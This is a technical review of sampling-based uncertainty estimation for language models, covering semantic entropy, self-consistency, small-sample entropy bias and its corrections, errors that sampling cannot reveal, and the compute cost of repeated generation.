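# Limits of sampling-based uncertainty estimation for language models: compute cost, model access and evidence from small models

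## How sampling measures a model's uncertainty, and what access it needs

Uncertainty estimation for large language models assigns an answer a number that indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. This is useful because a language model's false answers usually read as fluently as its true ones. With a usable estimate, an application can decline to answer, warn the user, or look the matter up before replying.

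Sampling-based estimation is a common way to measure a model's uncertainty. It runs the model several times on the same prompt and measures how much the answers disagree. Each complete run, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer, is called a generation, and the number of generations for one question is the sample count, N. The method needs no training data and no access to the model's internals, but it takes several generations per question, while ordinary use takes one.

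### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network condenses the prompt and everything written so far into a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. A final matrix multiplication converts the hidden state into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

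$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If only three tokens were possible, with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5% at temperature 1, and 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2% at temperature 0.5.

A decoding procedure picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Most other procedures draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a different token early in an answer changes the context for every token after it.

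*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces variation in a model's output to the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding step. Plain sampling keeps the prompt and the parameters fixed and repeats the random draw.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why disagreement between samples is related to truth. If the name "Lionel Messi" appeared often in a model's training data, the model will probably put most of its probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, so each sample may name a different one. Repeated sampling shows this spread to someone who sees only the text. But probability also spreads when there are many ways to phrase one fact, so counting different strings would overstate the uncertainty.

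### Ten answers to one question

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the example question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. A model may give that answer on one run and KRAS G12D, a different mutation, on the next. Suppose, with invented counts, that a model answers ten times in ten differently worded sentences, and that six name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D, and one names EGFR, another protein.

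How the ten answers are drawn matters somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) sampled at temperature 1 and generated one more answer at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer and marked right or wrong. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) had found that an intermediate temperature of 0.5 worked best on trivia questions. Higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues report that their results were not very sensitive to the sampling scheme, but anyone comparing published results should still check the temperature.

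The next step is to group the answers by meaning. An entailment model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers belong to the same meaning cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context is needed because a bare phrase such as "KRAS G12C" implies nothing without the question. The procedure compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none match.

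Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They checked it against 300 generations labelled by hand and found its judgements 92.7% accurate on one question set and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues settled on prompting GPT-3.5 instead. With either model, someone still has to decide what counts as the same answer. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some generations dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate clusters, which made a correct answer look unreliable.

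In the Sotorasib case, the clusters hold six, three and one answers, so their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Self-consistency is the largest share, 0.6. The idea comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which proposed sampling several chains of reasoning and keeping the most common final answer. The method was mainly meant to improve accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense problems, but the paper also mentions using it to estimate uncertainty.

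Semantic entropy uses all the shares. In its discrete version, with n_k answers in cluster k, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{discrete}} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\ln\frac{n_k}{N}$$

For the ten answers, this gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and ln 10, about 2.30, when all ten differ. It can differ between cases that have the same self-consistency. If the four minority answers had named four different proteins, self-consistency would still be 0.6, but entropy would rise to 1.23.

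### Semantic entropy with sequence probabilities

The version that Farquhar and colleagues treat as standard weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, instead of counting every answer equally. It adds up the probabilities P(s | x) of the sampled answers s in each cluster, given the prompt x, and rescales the totals so that they sum to one:

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_k P(C_k \mid x)\,\ln P(C_k \mid x)$$

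The rescaling is necessary because the probabilities are first adjusted for answer length. A product of token probabilities shrinks with every extra token, so long answers look improbable merely because they are long. The usual remedy is length normalization, which averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them. Farquhar and colleagues use it but concede that it has little theoretical justification. After this step, the cluster totals can exceed one. If each of the six G12C answers has a normalized probability of 0.4 and each of the other four has 0.2, the totals are 2.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The rescaled shares are then about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the semantic entropy is 0.70. This is lower than the discrete figure because the G12C cluster's share of the probability is larger than its share of the answers.

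Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering in a table. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two, because they mean the same thing, lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

"Semantic entropy" refers to more than one calculation. The 2023 estimator took a plain average of −ln P over the clusters, so a rare meaning counted as much as the dominant one. For shares of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, that average is about 1.59, which exceeds the maximum entropy possible for three clusters (ln 3, or 1.10). The 2024 estimator avoids this by weighting each cluster by its probability. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) still give the older formula as the definition in *Uncertainty Quantification for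 Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

Of the two versions in use since 2024, only the discrete one works with text alone. Farquhar and colleagues devised it because GPT-4 did not expose output probabilities when they ran their experiments. They found that it performed about as well as the standard version on models where they could run both. In theory the two converge as N grows, but at N = 10 some sampling error remains.

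### Longer answers, and errors that repeat

Clustering whole answers works for one-sentence answers, but two biographies of the same person will almost never fully imply each other, even if both are accurate. Manakul and colleagues dealt with this by checking one sentence at a time. They took a main response from GPT-3, drew 20 more at temperature 1, and scored each sentence of the main response against every sample. In one of their five variants, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the score is the average of those probabilities.

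The test set had 238 generated passages, and annotators marked each of their 1,908 sentences for accuracy. The sampling method detected false sentences considerably better than scores based on GPT-3's token probabilities. But 73% of the sentences contained some inaccuracy, so it is unclear how well the result applies to models that make far fewer mistakes.

For long text, Farquhar and colleagues instead split a biography into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then scored each claim by computing semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim.

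Neither approach catches an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning another random seed would have produced a different answer. If the training data contained a popular misconception, all ten generations may state it. The false answer then gets the best possible scores, a semantic entropy of 0 and a self-consistency of 1, and drawing more samples does not help.

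### Three levels of access

The uncertainty measures a user can compute depend on what the model's provider lets the user see. The table uses Kang and colleagues' three-way division.

| Access | What the user can read | Estimates this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The returned text | Self-consistency, discrete semantic entropy, verbalized confidence |
| Grey-box | The text and the probabilities of some output tokens, usually as logarithms (logprobs) | The black-box estimates, the probability of an answer, semantic entropy with sequence probabilities |
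| White-box | Logits, hidden states, attention weights and parameters | All the others, and probes: small classifiers that predict correctness from hidden states |

White-box access in practice means running the model on one's own hardware, which requires downloadable weights.

Papers do not agree on these labels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) has only two levels and counts any access beyond the text as white-box. Ou and colleagues do the same, so they classify semantic entropy as white-box. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) also use this division in *UQLM*, a software package for uncertainty estimation whose "white-box" scorers need only logprobs. None of these methods requires the model's weights, although the label, taken literally, implies that they do.

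Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give a reason for wanting access to more than a model's text. Hidden states determine the token probabilities, which in turn determine the distribution of meanings, but information is lost at each step and cannot be recovered from the later stages. In an illustration from a very small model, the sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, so sampling would miss the error, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Whether a practical method can use this difference is an empirical question.

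Black-box access also allows a user to ask the model to state its confidence in its answer. This method, called verbalized confidence, needs only one generation and therefore much less compute than sampling. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a numeric form, such as "90% confident", from a linguistic form inferred from hedges such as "almost certain". However, the stated confidence is itself generated text, and Liang and colleagues note that it is often too high.

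### Ranking answers and matching frequencies

Researchers judge these scores by AUROC and calibration, which are easy to confuse. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. If the score is an entropy, low values count as high confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. For example, about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

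Confidence scores can rank answers well and still be poor estimates of accuracy. Suppose a model gives three correct answers, with scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, and three wrong ones, with scores of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.90. The correct answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. But the average confidence is 0.94 and only half the answers are right, so anyone who read the scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy. Conversely, if all six scores were 0.5, they would match the accuracy exactly but would not help distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

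Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so one can often correct poor calibration afterwards using questions with known answers. Poor ranking is harder to fix. Semantic entropy can rank answers as it stands, but a value of 0.90 is not a probability, so one must convert it to estimate the chance that an answer is right. Readers may take self-consistency for a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but it may still be poorly calibrated.

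Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.69 for entropy without clustering. An AUROC of 0.79 means that if one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong answer has the lower semantic entropy about a fifth of the time.

### What limits the method

The number of generations is one of three constraints on how useful such figures are in practice. With N = 10, self-consistency can only change in steps of 0.1, and a meaning with 5% of the probability will be missing from about 60% of sets of ten generations. More generations reduce the error, but each one adds time and cost.

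Scores based on token probabilities from a single generation need no further generations, as Bouchard and colleagues point out, but they work only where the interface returns those probabilities. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that many commercial interfaces do not. The scores that need less compute are therefore often unavailable for the models that people pay to use.

The evidence is also limited by the size of the models tested. Kuhn and colleagues tested models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, the largest their computing budget allowed. The average of 0.79 comes from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters released in 2023, and the GPT-4 experiment in the same work covered 150 claims about 21 people. Model size may affect which method works best as well as how well each one works. In the 2024 results, semantic entropy performed consistently across model sizes, while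 P(True) appeared to improve as models grew. P(True) prompts the model to judge its own answer and reads the probability of the reply "True".

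## How many samples a reliable estimate needs

At a fixed temperature, a language model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer to a prompt. Suppose the possible answers fall into C clusters by meaning, with probabilities p_1 to p_C. Each generation is a random draw from those clusters, and each cluster's share of N generations estimates its probability. These estimates improve slowly as N grows. If the most likely cluster has a probability of 0.6, its share has a standard error of about 0.15 at N = 10, and reducing that to 0.05 takes nearly 100 generations.

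Random error of this sort can make an estimate too high or too low. Entropy estimates also have a systematic error, which makes a model look more certain than it is.

### Why small samples understate entropy

Discrete semantic entropy puts the observed shares into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. This "plug-in" estimate is too low on average, even though each share is right on average.

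In the simplest case, a model's answers have two equally likely meanings, and the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If we sample two answers, half the time they share a meaning and the estimated entropy is 0; otherwise the estimate is 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value, because no pair gives an estimate above 0.69 to offset the zeros.

The general reason is that the graph of −p ln p bends downwards, so random errors in p lower its average value. A second-order expansion gives the approximate size of the effect. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, and the variance of an observed share is p(1−p)/N. Half the product of the two is −(1−p)/(2N). Summing over the clusters gives

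$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] \approx H - \sum_{k=1}^{C}\frac{1-p_k}{2N} = H - \frac{C-1}{2N}$$

where H is the true entropy and Ĥ the plug-in estimate. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. Since nobody knows C, it uses C_obs, the number of clusters in the sample:

$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{C_{\text{obs}}-1}{2N}$$

The correction raises the entropy of the ten Sotorasib answers, which fell into three clusters, from 0.90 to 1.00. It can also push an estimate above the maximum possible entropy. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) applies it to the answer letters from groups of eight generations on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. If all eight letters differed, the corrected entropy would be 2.52, but the maximum for ten options is ln 10, or 2.30.

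For example, a model might give four answers to a question, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The true entropy is then about 1.09 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The table compares the approximate bias with the exact average shortfall, calculated from the binomial distribution. It also includes two measures of what a sample misses.

| N | Approximate bias, (C−1)/(2N) | Exact average shortfall | Chance of missing a given answer of probability 0.1 | Average total probability of unseen answers |
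|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 59% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 35% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 12% | 3% |

The approximation is rough at such small N because it is the first term of a series in 1/N. The Miller–Madow correction does worse because it uses the number of clusters observed, and small samples miss some. Ten generations contain 3.2 of the four answers on average, and five contain 2.5. The correction therefore restores only 0.11 of the missing 0.17 at N = 10, and 0.15 of the missing 0.33 at N = 5.

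The fourth column gives (1−p)^N, the probability that an answer of probability p is absent from all N generations. If the correct answer has probability 0.1, a user who draws five generations will miss it more often than not. The last column gives the expected missing mass, the sum of p(1−p)^N over all the answers. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) builds an entropy estimator on this quantity. Plug-in entropy also cannot exceed ln N, because N generations can form at most N clusters. A model with 50 equally likely answers has an entropy of 3.91, but the plug-in estimate from five generations is at most 1.61.

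In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall on real models by comparing plug-in entropy at N = 10 with a reference value, semantic entropy from 100 generations with sequence probabilities. The reference is also a plug-in estimate, so it is slightly low, but they found that well before the 100th generation, each additional batch of ten added little information.

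The error depended heavily on the questions. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset in which one question can have up to 15 reference answers, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 for the five models tested, a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats. For Gemma-3-12B on HotpotQA, whose questions have one right answer, the mean squared error was 0.09, or a typical error of about 0.3 nats. Ten generations can therefore be enough for a question with one right answer but far too few for a question with many, and the user does not know beforehand how many different answers the model might give.

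### Self-consistency from two generations

Self-consistency errs in the same direction. The largest observed share is higher on average than the largest true probability, because an answer that turns up unusually often by chance can become the most common one in the sample. In the four-answer example, two generations agree with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42. The score is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they do not, so it averages 0.71, although the most likely answer has a probability of only 0.6.

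With N = 2, the score can take only these two values. Semantic entropy also has only two possible values at N = 2, 0 and ln 2. Such a score can sort questions into two groups but cannot rank them within either group.

The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. Suppose a correct answer repeats in the second generation with probability a, and a wrong one repeats with probability b. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher score with probability a(1−b). The scores tie if both answers repeat or neither does, and AUROC counts a tie as half. So

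$$\text{AUROC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = 0.5 + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If right answers repeat 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and wrong answers repeat 60% of the time (b = 0.6), AUROC is 0.65. With a unchanged, wrong answers would have to repeat only 32% of the time to match the average AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues obtained with semantic entropy.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The largest has 30 billion parameters. The researchers drew ten generations for each question in 17 tasks, then repeatedly picked smaller subsets to see how self-consistency would have performed with fewer generations.

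| Tasks | AUROC at N = 2 | AUROC at N = 5 | AUROC at N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Other science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

By the formula above, the N = 2 figures correspond to gaps between a and b of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.27. Going from two generations to five added 0.055 to 0.066, and going from five to eight added another 0.020 to 0.033. Part of the early gain comes from having more than two possible scores.

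### Allowing for unseen meanings

The C in the bias formula is the semantic alphabet size, the number of distinct meanings a model could give in reply to a prompt. McCabe and colleagues estimate it with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from a few traps.

The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses f_1, the number of clusters that contain exactly one answer. Remove one generation at random from the sample. The chance that its meaning does not appear among the others is f_1/N, so f_1/N is a reasonable guess at the chance that the next generation will bring a new meaning. The remainder, 1 − f_1/N, is the estimated coverage of the sample. Dividing the observed number of clusters by the coverage gives

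$$\hat C_{\text{GT}} = \frac{C_{\text{obs}}}{1 - f_1/N} = \frac{C_{\text{obs}}\,N}{N - f_1}$$

The Sotorasib sample has one singleton, so its coverage is 0.9 and its estimated alphabet size is 3.3. Coverage is a share of probability, not of the number of meanings, so dividing the observed count by it is accurate only if unseen meanings are on average as probable as seen ones. Unseen meanings are usually rarer, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate. If every answer has a different meaning, f_1 equals N, coverage is zero and the estimate is undefined.

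McCabe and colleagues combine this with an older estimate that does not need hard clusters. It treats the answers as points in a network and links each pair with a weight equal to the average probability, over both directions, that one answer entails the other. The normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the network hangs together, has N eigenvalues λ_i. The estimate is

$$\hat C_{\text{eig}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\,1-\lambda_i)$$

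In the ideal case, answers entail each other fully within each group and not at all between groups, and the sum equals the number of groups. Partial entailment gives values in between. The hybrid estimate Ĉ_hybrid is the larger of Ĉ_GT and Ĉ_eig, or Ĉ_eig alone if every answer is different.

The last step converts the alphabet size into an entropy. Each observed share is scaled down to leave room for unseen meanings:

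$$q_k = \frac{C_{\text{obs}}}{\hat C_{\text{hybrid}}}\cdot\frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad \hat H_{\text{hybrid}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{C_{\text{obs}}} \frac{q_k \ln q_k}{1-(1-q_k)^N}$$

The denominator is the probability that a meaning with probability q_k appears at least once in N generations. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings in the sample, to account for similar ones that the sample missed. If Ĉ_hybrid is 3.3 for the Sotorasib answers, their estimated entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

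McCabe and colleagues tested the hybrid on five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. At N = 10, it had a lower mean squared error than plug-in entropy in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The improvement was largest where the plug-in error was largest. Gemma-3-12B's error fell from 1.79 to 0.69 on BioASQ, but only from 0.09 to 0.06 on HotpotQA. The hybrid occasionally overestimated the entropy. On three questions, Gemma-3-12B gave only two different meanings in 100 generations, but the rare one appeared among the first ten, so the correction estimated that there were many more.

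They also ranked eleven scores by how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy with the hybrid correction ranked fourth or fifth, while the plug-in version ranked between seventh and eleventh. The version with sequence probabilities ranked in the same low range, so grey-box access does not solve the problem. Sequence probabilities refine the weights of the meanings in the sample but give no information about meanings outside it. The two alphabet-size estimates, Ĉ_eig and Ĉ_hybrid, did better than any of the entropies of meaning clusters, which suggests that a simple count of meanings, suitably corrected, can be a good uncertainty score on its own.

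### SHADE and very small samples

In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) aim for even smaller samples. Their estimator, SHADE, also combines a count-based estimate with one based on the entailment network, but it changes both estimates and how they are combined.

The count-based part estimates the missing mass M from f_1 and from f_2, the number of clusters with exactly two answers:

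$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{N}\left(1-\frac{2.08}{N^{0.7}}\right) + \frac{4.1\,f_2}{N^{1.7}}, \qquad \hat C_{\text{GGT}} = \frac{C_{\text{obs}}}{1-\hat M}$$

Unlike the plain Good–Turing estimate, this stays finite when every answer is different. Ten different answers give a missing mass of 0.585 and an alphabet size of about 24. The network part replaces the cut-off at λ = 1 with a smooth decay:

$$\hat C_{\text{heat}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\beta\lambda_i}$$

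If the estimated coverage 1 − M̂ is above a threshold, SHADE takes a weighted average, (1 − M̂)Ĉ_GGT + M̂ Ĉ_heat. The first term is just C_obs, because the coverage cancels, so in this case SHADE adds M̂ Ĉ_heat to the observed number of clusters. If coverage is below the threshold, SHADE uses a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(e^{\alpha \hat C_{\text{GGT}}} + e^{\alpha \hat C_{\text{heat}}}\right)$$

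Pan and colleagues set α, β and the threshold once, on development data. They then add (C_obs − 1)/(2N) to the estimated number of clusters and convert the sum into an entropy with the same formula as McCabe and colleagues. The added term is the Miller–Madow correction, which was derived for entropies, not cluster counts. Removing it lowered the average AUROC at N = 5 by only 0.001.

Pan and colleagues tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters, including OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, on five sets of trivia and reading questions. They drew 100 generations per question, took the number of distinct meanings among them as the reference, and estimated that number from subsets of 5 to 50 generations. For four of the question sets, they also measured how well the entropies detect wrong answers.

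| N | Mean error in cluster count: observed clusters | Mean error: earlier hybrid | Mean error: SHADE | AUROC: plug-in entropy | AUROC: SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.52 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.05 | – | – |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.14 | – | – |

SHADE counted meanings most accurately at every N, but its lead over the earlier hybrid was very small at N = 10, and at N = 5 its count was off by almost three on average. Its advantage in detecting wrong answers was 0.023 at N = 5 and 0.006 at N = 8, and at N = 10 plug-in entropy was ahead by 0.011. These differences deserve caution because Pan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the averages, and because they list discrete semantic entropy as a separate method, with an AUROC of 0.64 at N = 5, although by their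 definition it is a plug-in entropy too.

McCabe and Huang's results also suggest that better entropy estimates do little for detection. Their estimator assumes a value for the missing mass (the total probability of unseen meanings), spreads it over an estimated number of those meanings, calculates the missing mass that this distribution would produce, and adjusts the value until the two agree. In simulations with N = 10 and 20 to 50 equally likely meanings, its root-mean-square error averaged 0.49, against 1.39 for the plug-in estimate. But when they used entropy to detect the wrong answers of five language models, the average AUROCs of five corrected estimators, including their own, differed by at most about 0.00055. All five had higher average AUROCs than plug-in entropy.

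The likely reason is that AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked. The plug-in bias is largest for questions with many possible answers, and their estimated entropy is usually high even after the bias has lowered it. A fixed threshold is more sensitive to the bias, which roughly doubles when N falls from 10 to 5. A threshold chosen at N = 10 will therefore flag fewer questions at N = 5, even though the model's uncertainty is the same. McCabe and Huang point out that no unbiased entropy estimator exists in general, and that estimators with less bias tend to vary more from sample to sample. Bayesian estimators add prior information, while stopping rules generate more samples for the questions that need them.

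### Errors that more samples do not reveal

As the number of samples N grows, the observed share of each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, and plug-in entropy approaches the true entropy of the model's answers. Sampling doesn't check whether answers are correct, so if the model always gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0 at any N.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, ten times each, all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. Some of these would show variation in a larger sample, since a wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 appears in all ten outputs 35% of the time. However, the 12% leaves out cases where the model repeated the same wrong answer in different words.

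If a fraction c of the errors are perfectly consistent, AUROC cannot exceed 1 − c/2, because a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a correct one. At 12%, the limit is 0.94, even if sampling detects all the remaining errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further answers, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, which makes them look less certain than errors that don't vary.

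Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size. Sampling can therefore catch a smaller proportion of the larger models' errors.

On hard questions the problem can be much worse than the 12% figure. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They drew 50 generations per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On 28% of the questions, every participant's run was what Ding calls confidently wrong, meaning that at least 80% of the generations agreed and at most 30% were correct. In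 a smaller check with ten generations for each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

Part of this agreement comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of 48 questions. Changing the prompt can therefore expose some errors that repeating it does not. Ding also notes that a minority of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would inflate the error rate.

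Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. This probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond.

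A model that makes fewer errors might make them mainly on the hardest questions, where its wrong answers coincide more often anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that each model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. Reasoning still raised the probability that wrong answers coincide in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

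Reasoning also reduced the average proportion of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct, from 37% to 14%. However, agreement predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning on and 0.952 with reasoning off, though the direction of the difference varied between benchmarks.

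## What repeated generation costs

A sampling-based estimate involves three kinds of work. The model reads the prompt, it writes N generations, and a second procedure compares the answers. If the prompt has t_in tokens and the average generation has t_out, including any reasoning before the answer, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = N\,(c_{\text{in}}\,t_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}}\,t_{\text{out}}) + c_{\text{cmp}}\,m$$

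Here c_in and c_out are the compute needed to read and write one token, c_cmp is the compute needed for one comparison, and m is the number of comparisons.

The number of generated tokens grows in proportion to the number of attempts, N. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) measured this for a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems. One attempt took 536 tokens on average, and 16 attempts took 8,578.

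The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers, N. Comparing every pair takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten answers and 190 for twenty. Each comparison may need two judgements because entailment has a direction. Clustering needs fewer comparisons when answers agree, because it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. Ten answers need all 45 comparisons only if every answer is different. The ten Sotorasib answers need 12 if the six G12C answers come first, followed by the three G12D answers and then the EGFR answer.

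### Why generation usually dominates

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, sampled ten answers per question from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and analysed the computational demands of each step. They found that generation dominates because it is sequential. A 4,000-token generation takes 4,000 successive passes through the model. The model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, which reduces the computation in each pass but not the number of passes. Reading a prompt is much faster because the model can process all of it in one pass.

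Lamb and colleagues made the comparisons with a much smaller entailment model, which can process many pairs at once. They say this step takes far less compute than generation, although they ran the entailment model on its own GPU.

For very short answers, this ranking may not hold if compute is measured in arithmetic operations instead of time. Under a common rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 3 trillion operations to write ten 20-token answers. An entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 22 trillion to judge all 90 ordered pairs of answers, if each pair has 80 tokens including the question. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, generation rises to about 640 trillion operations, while the comparisons stay at 22 trillion because only the final answers need comparing.

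Comparing samples can also take a lot of compute when a large language model does it. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *SeSE* that semantic entropy can need up to N² extra model calls if a language model judges entailment. Their own uncertainty score, which is based on nested groups in the network of entailments between samples, uses a small entailment model for short answers instead.

For long texts, Zhao and colleagues use GPT-5-mini to check every claim in the main response against every sample. A biography of the Seychellois politician Danny Faure contains 13 claims in about 140 tokens, so checking it against ten samples takes 130 calls. If the samples are of similar length, the model generates about 1,400 output tokens, while the checks require at least 18,200 input tokens. An output token typically costs five times as much as an input token at commercial prices, so the checks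 would cost 2.6 times as much as the samples if the same model did both. A cheaper model can usually do the checking, and Zhao and colleagues found no notable advantage in using GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini.

### Money, computation and waiting time

Running the generations in parallel reduces the wait but not the price. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a 4,000-token generation takes 40 seconds, and ten in succession take almost seven minutes. Ten in parallel take about 40 seconds, or somewhat more if the longest one runs over. Either way, the provider charges for about 40,000 output tokens.

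Running generations in parallel takes about as much arithmetic as running them one after another, but it may take less GPU time. To write a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve several generations. On an otherwise idle GPU, ten parallel generations can therefore take much less than ten times as long as one. A busy commercial server already groups requests from different users, so it gains less from running one user's generations in parallel.

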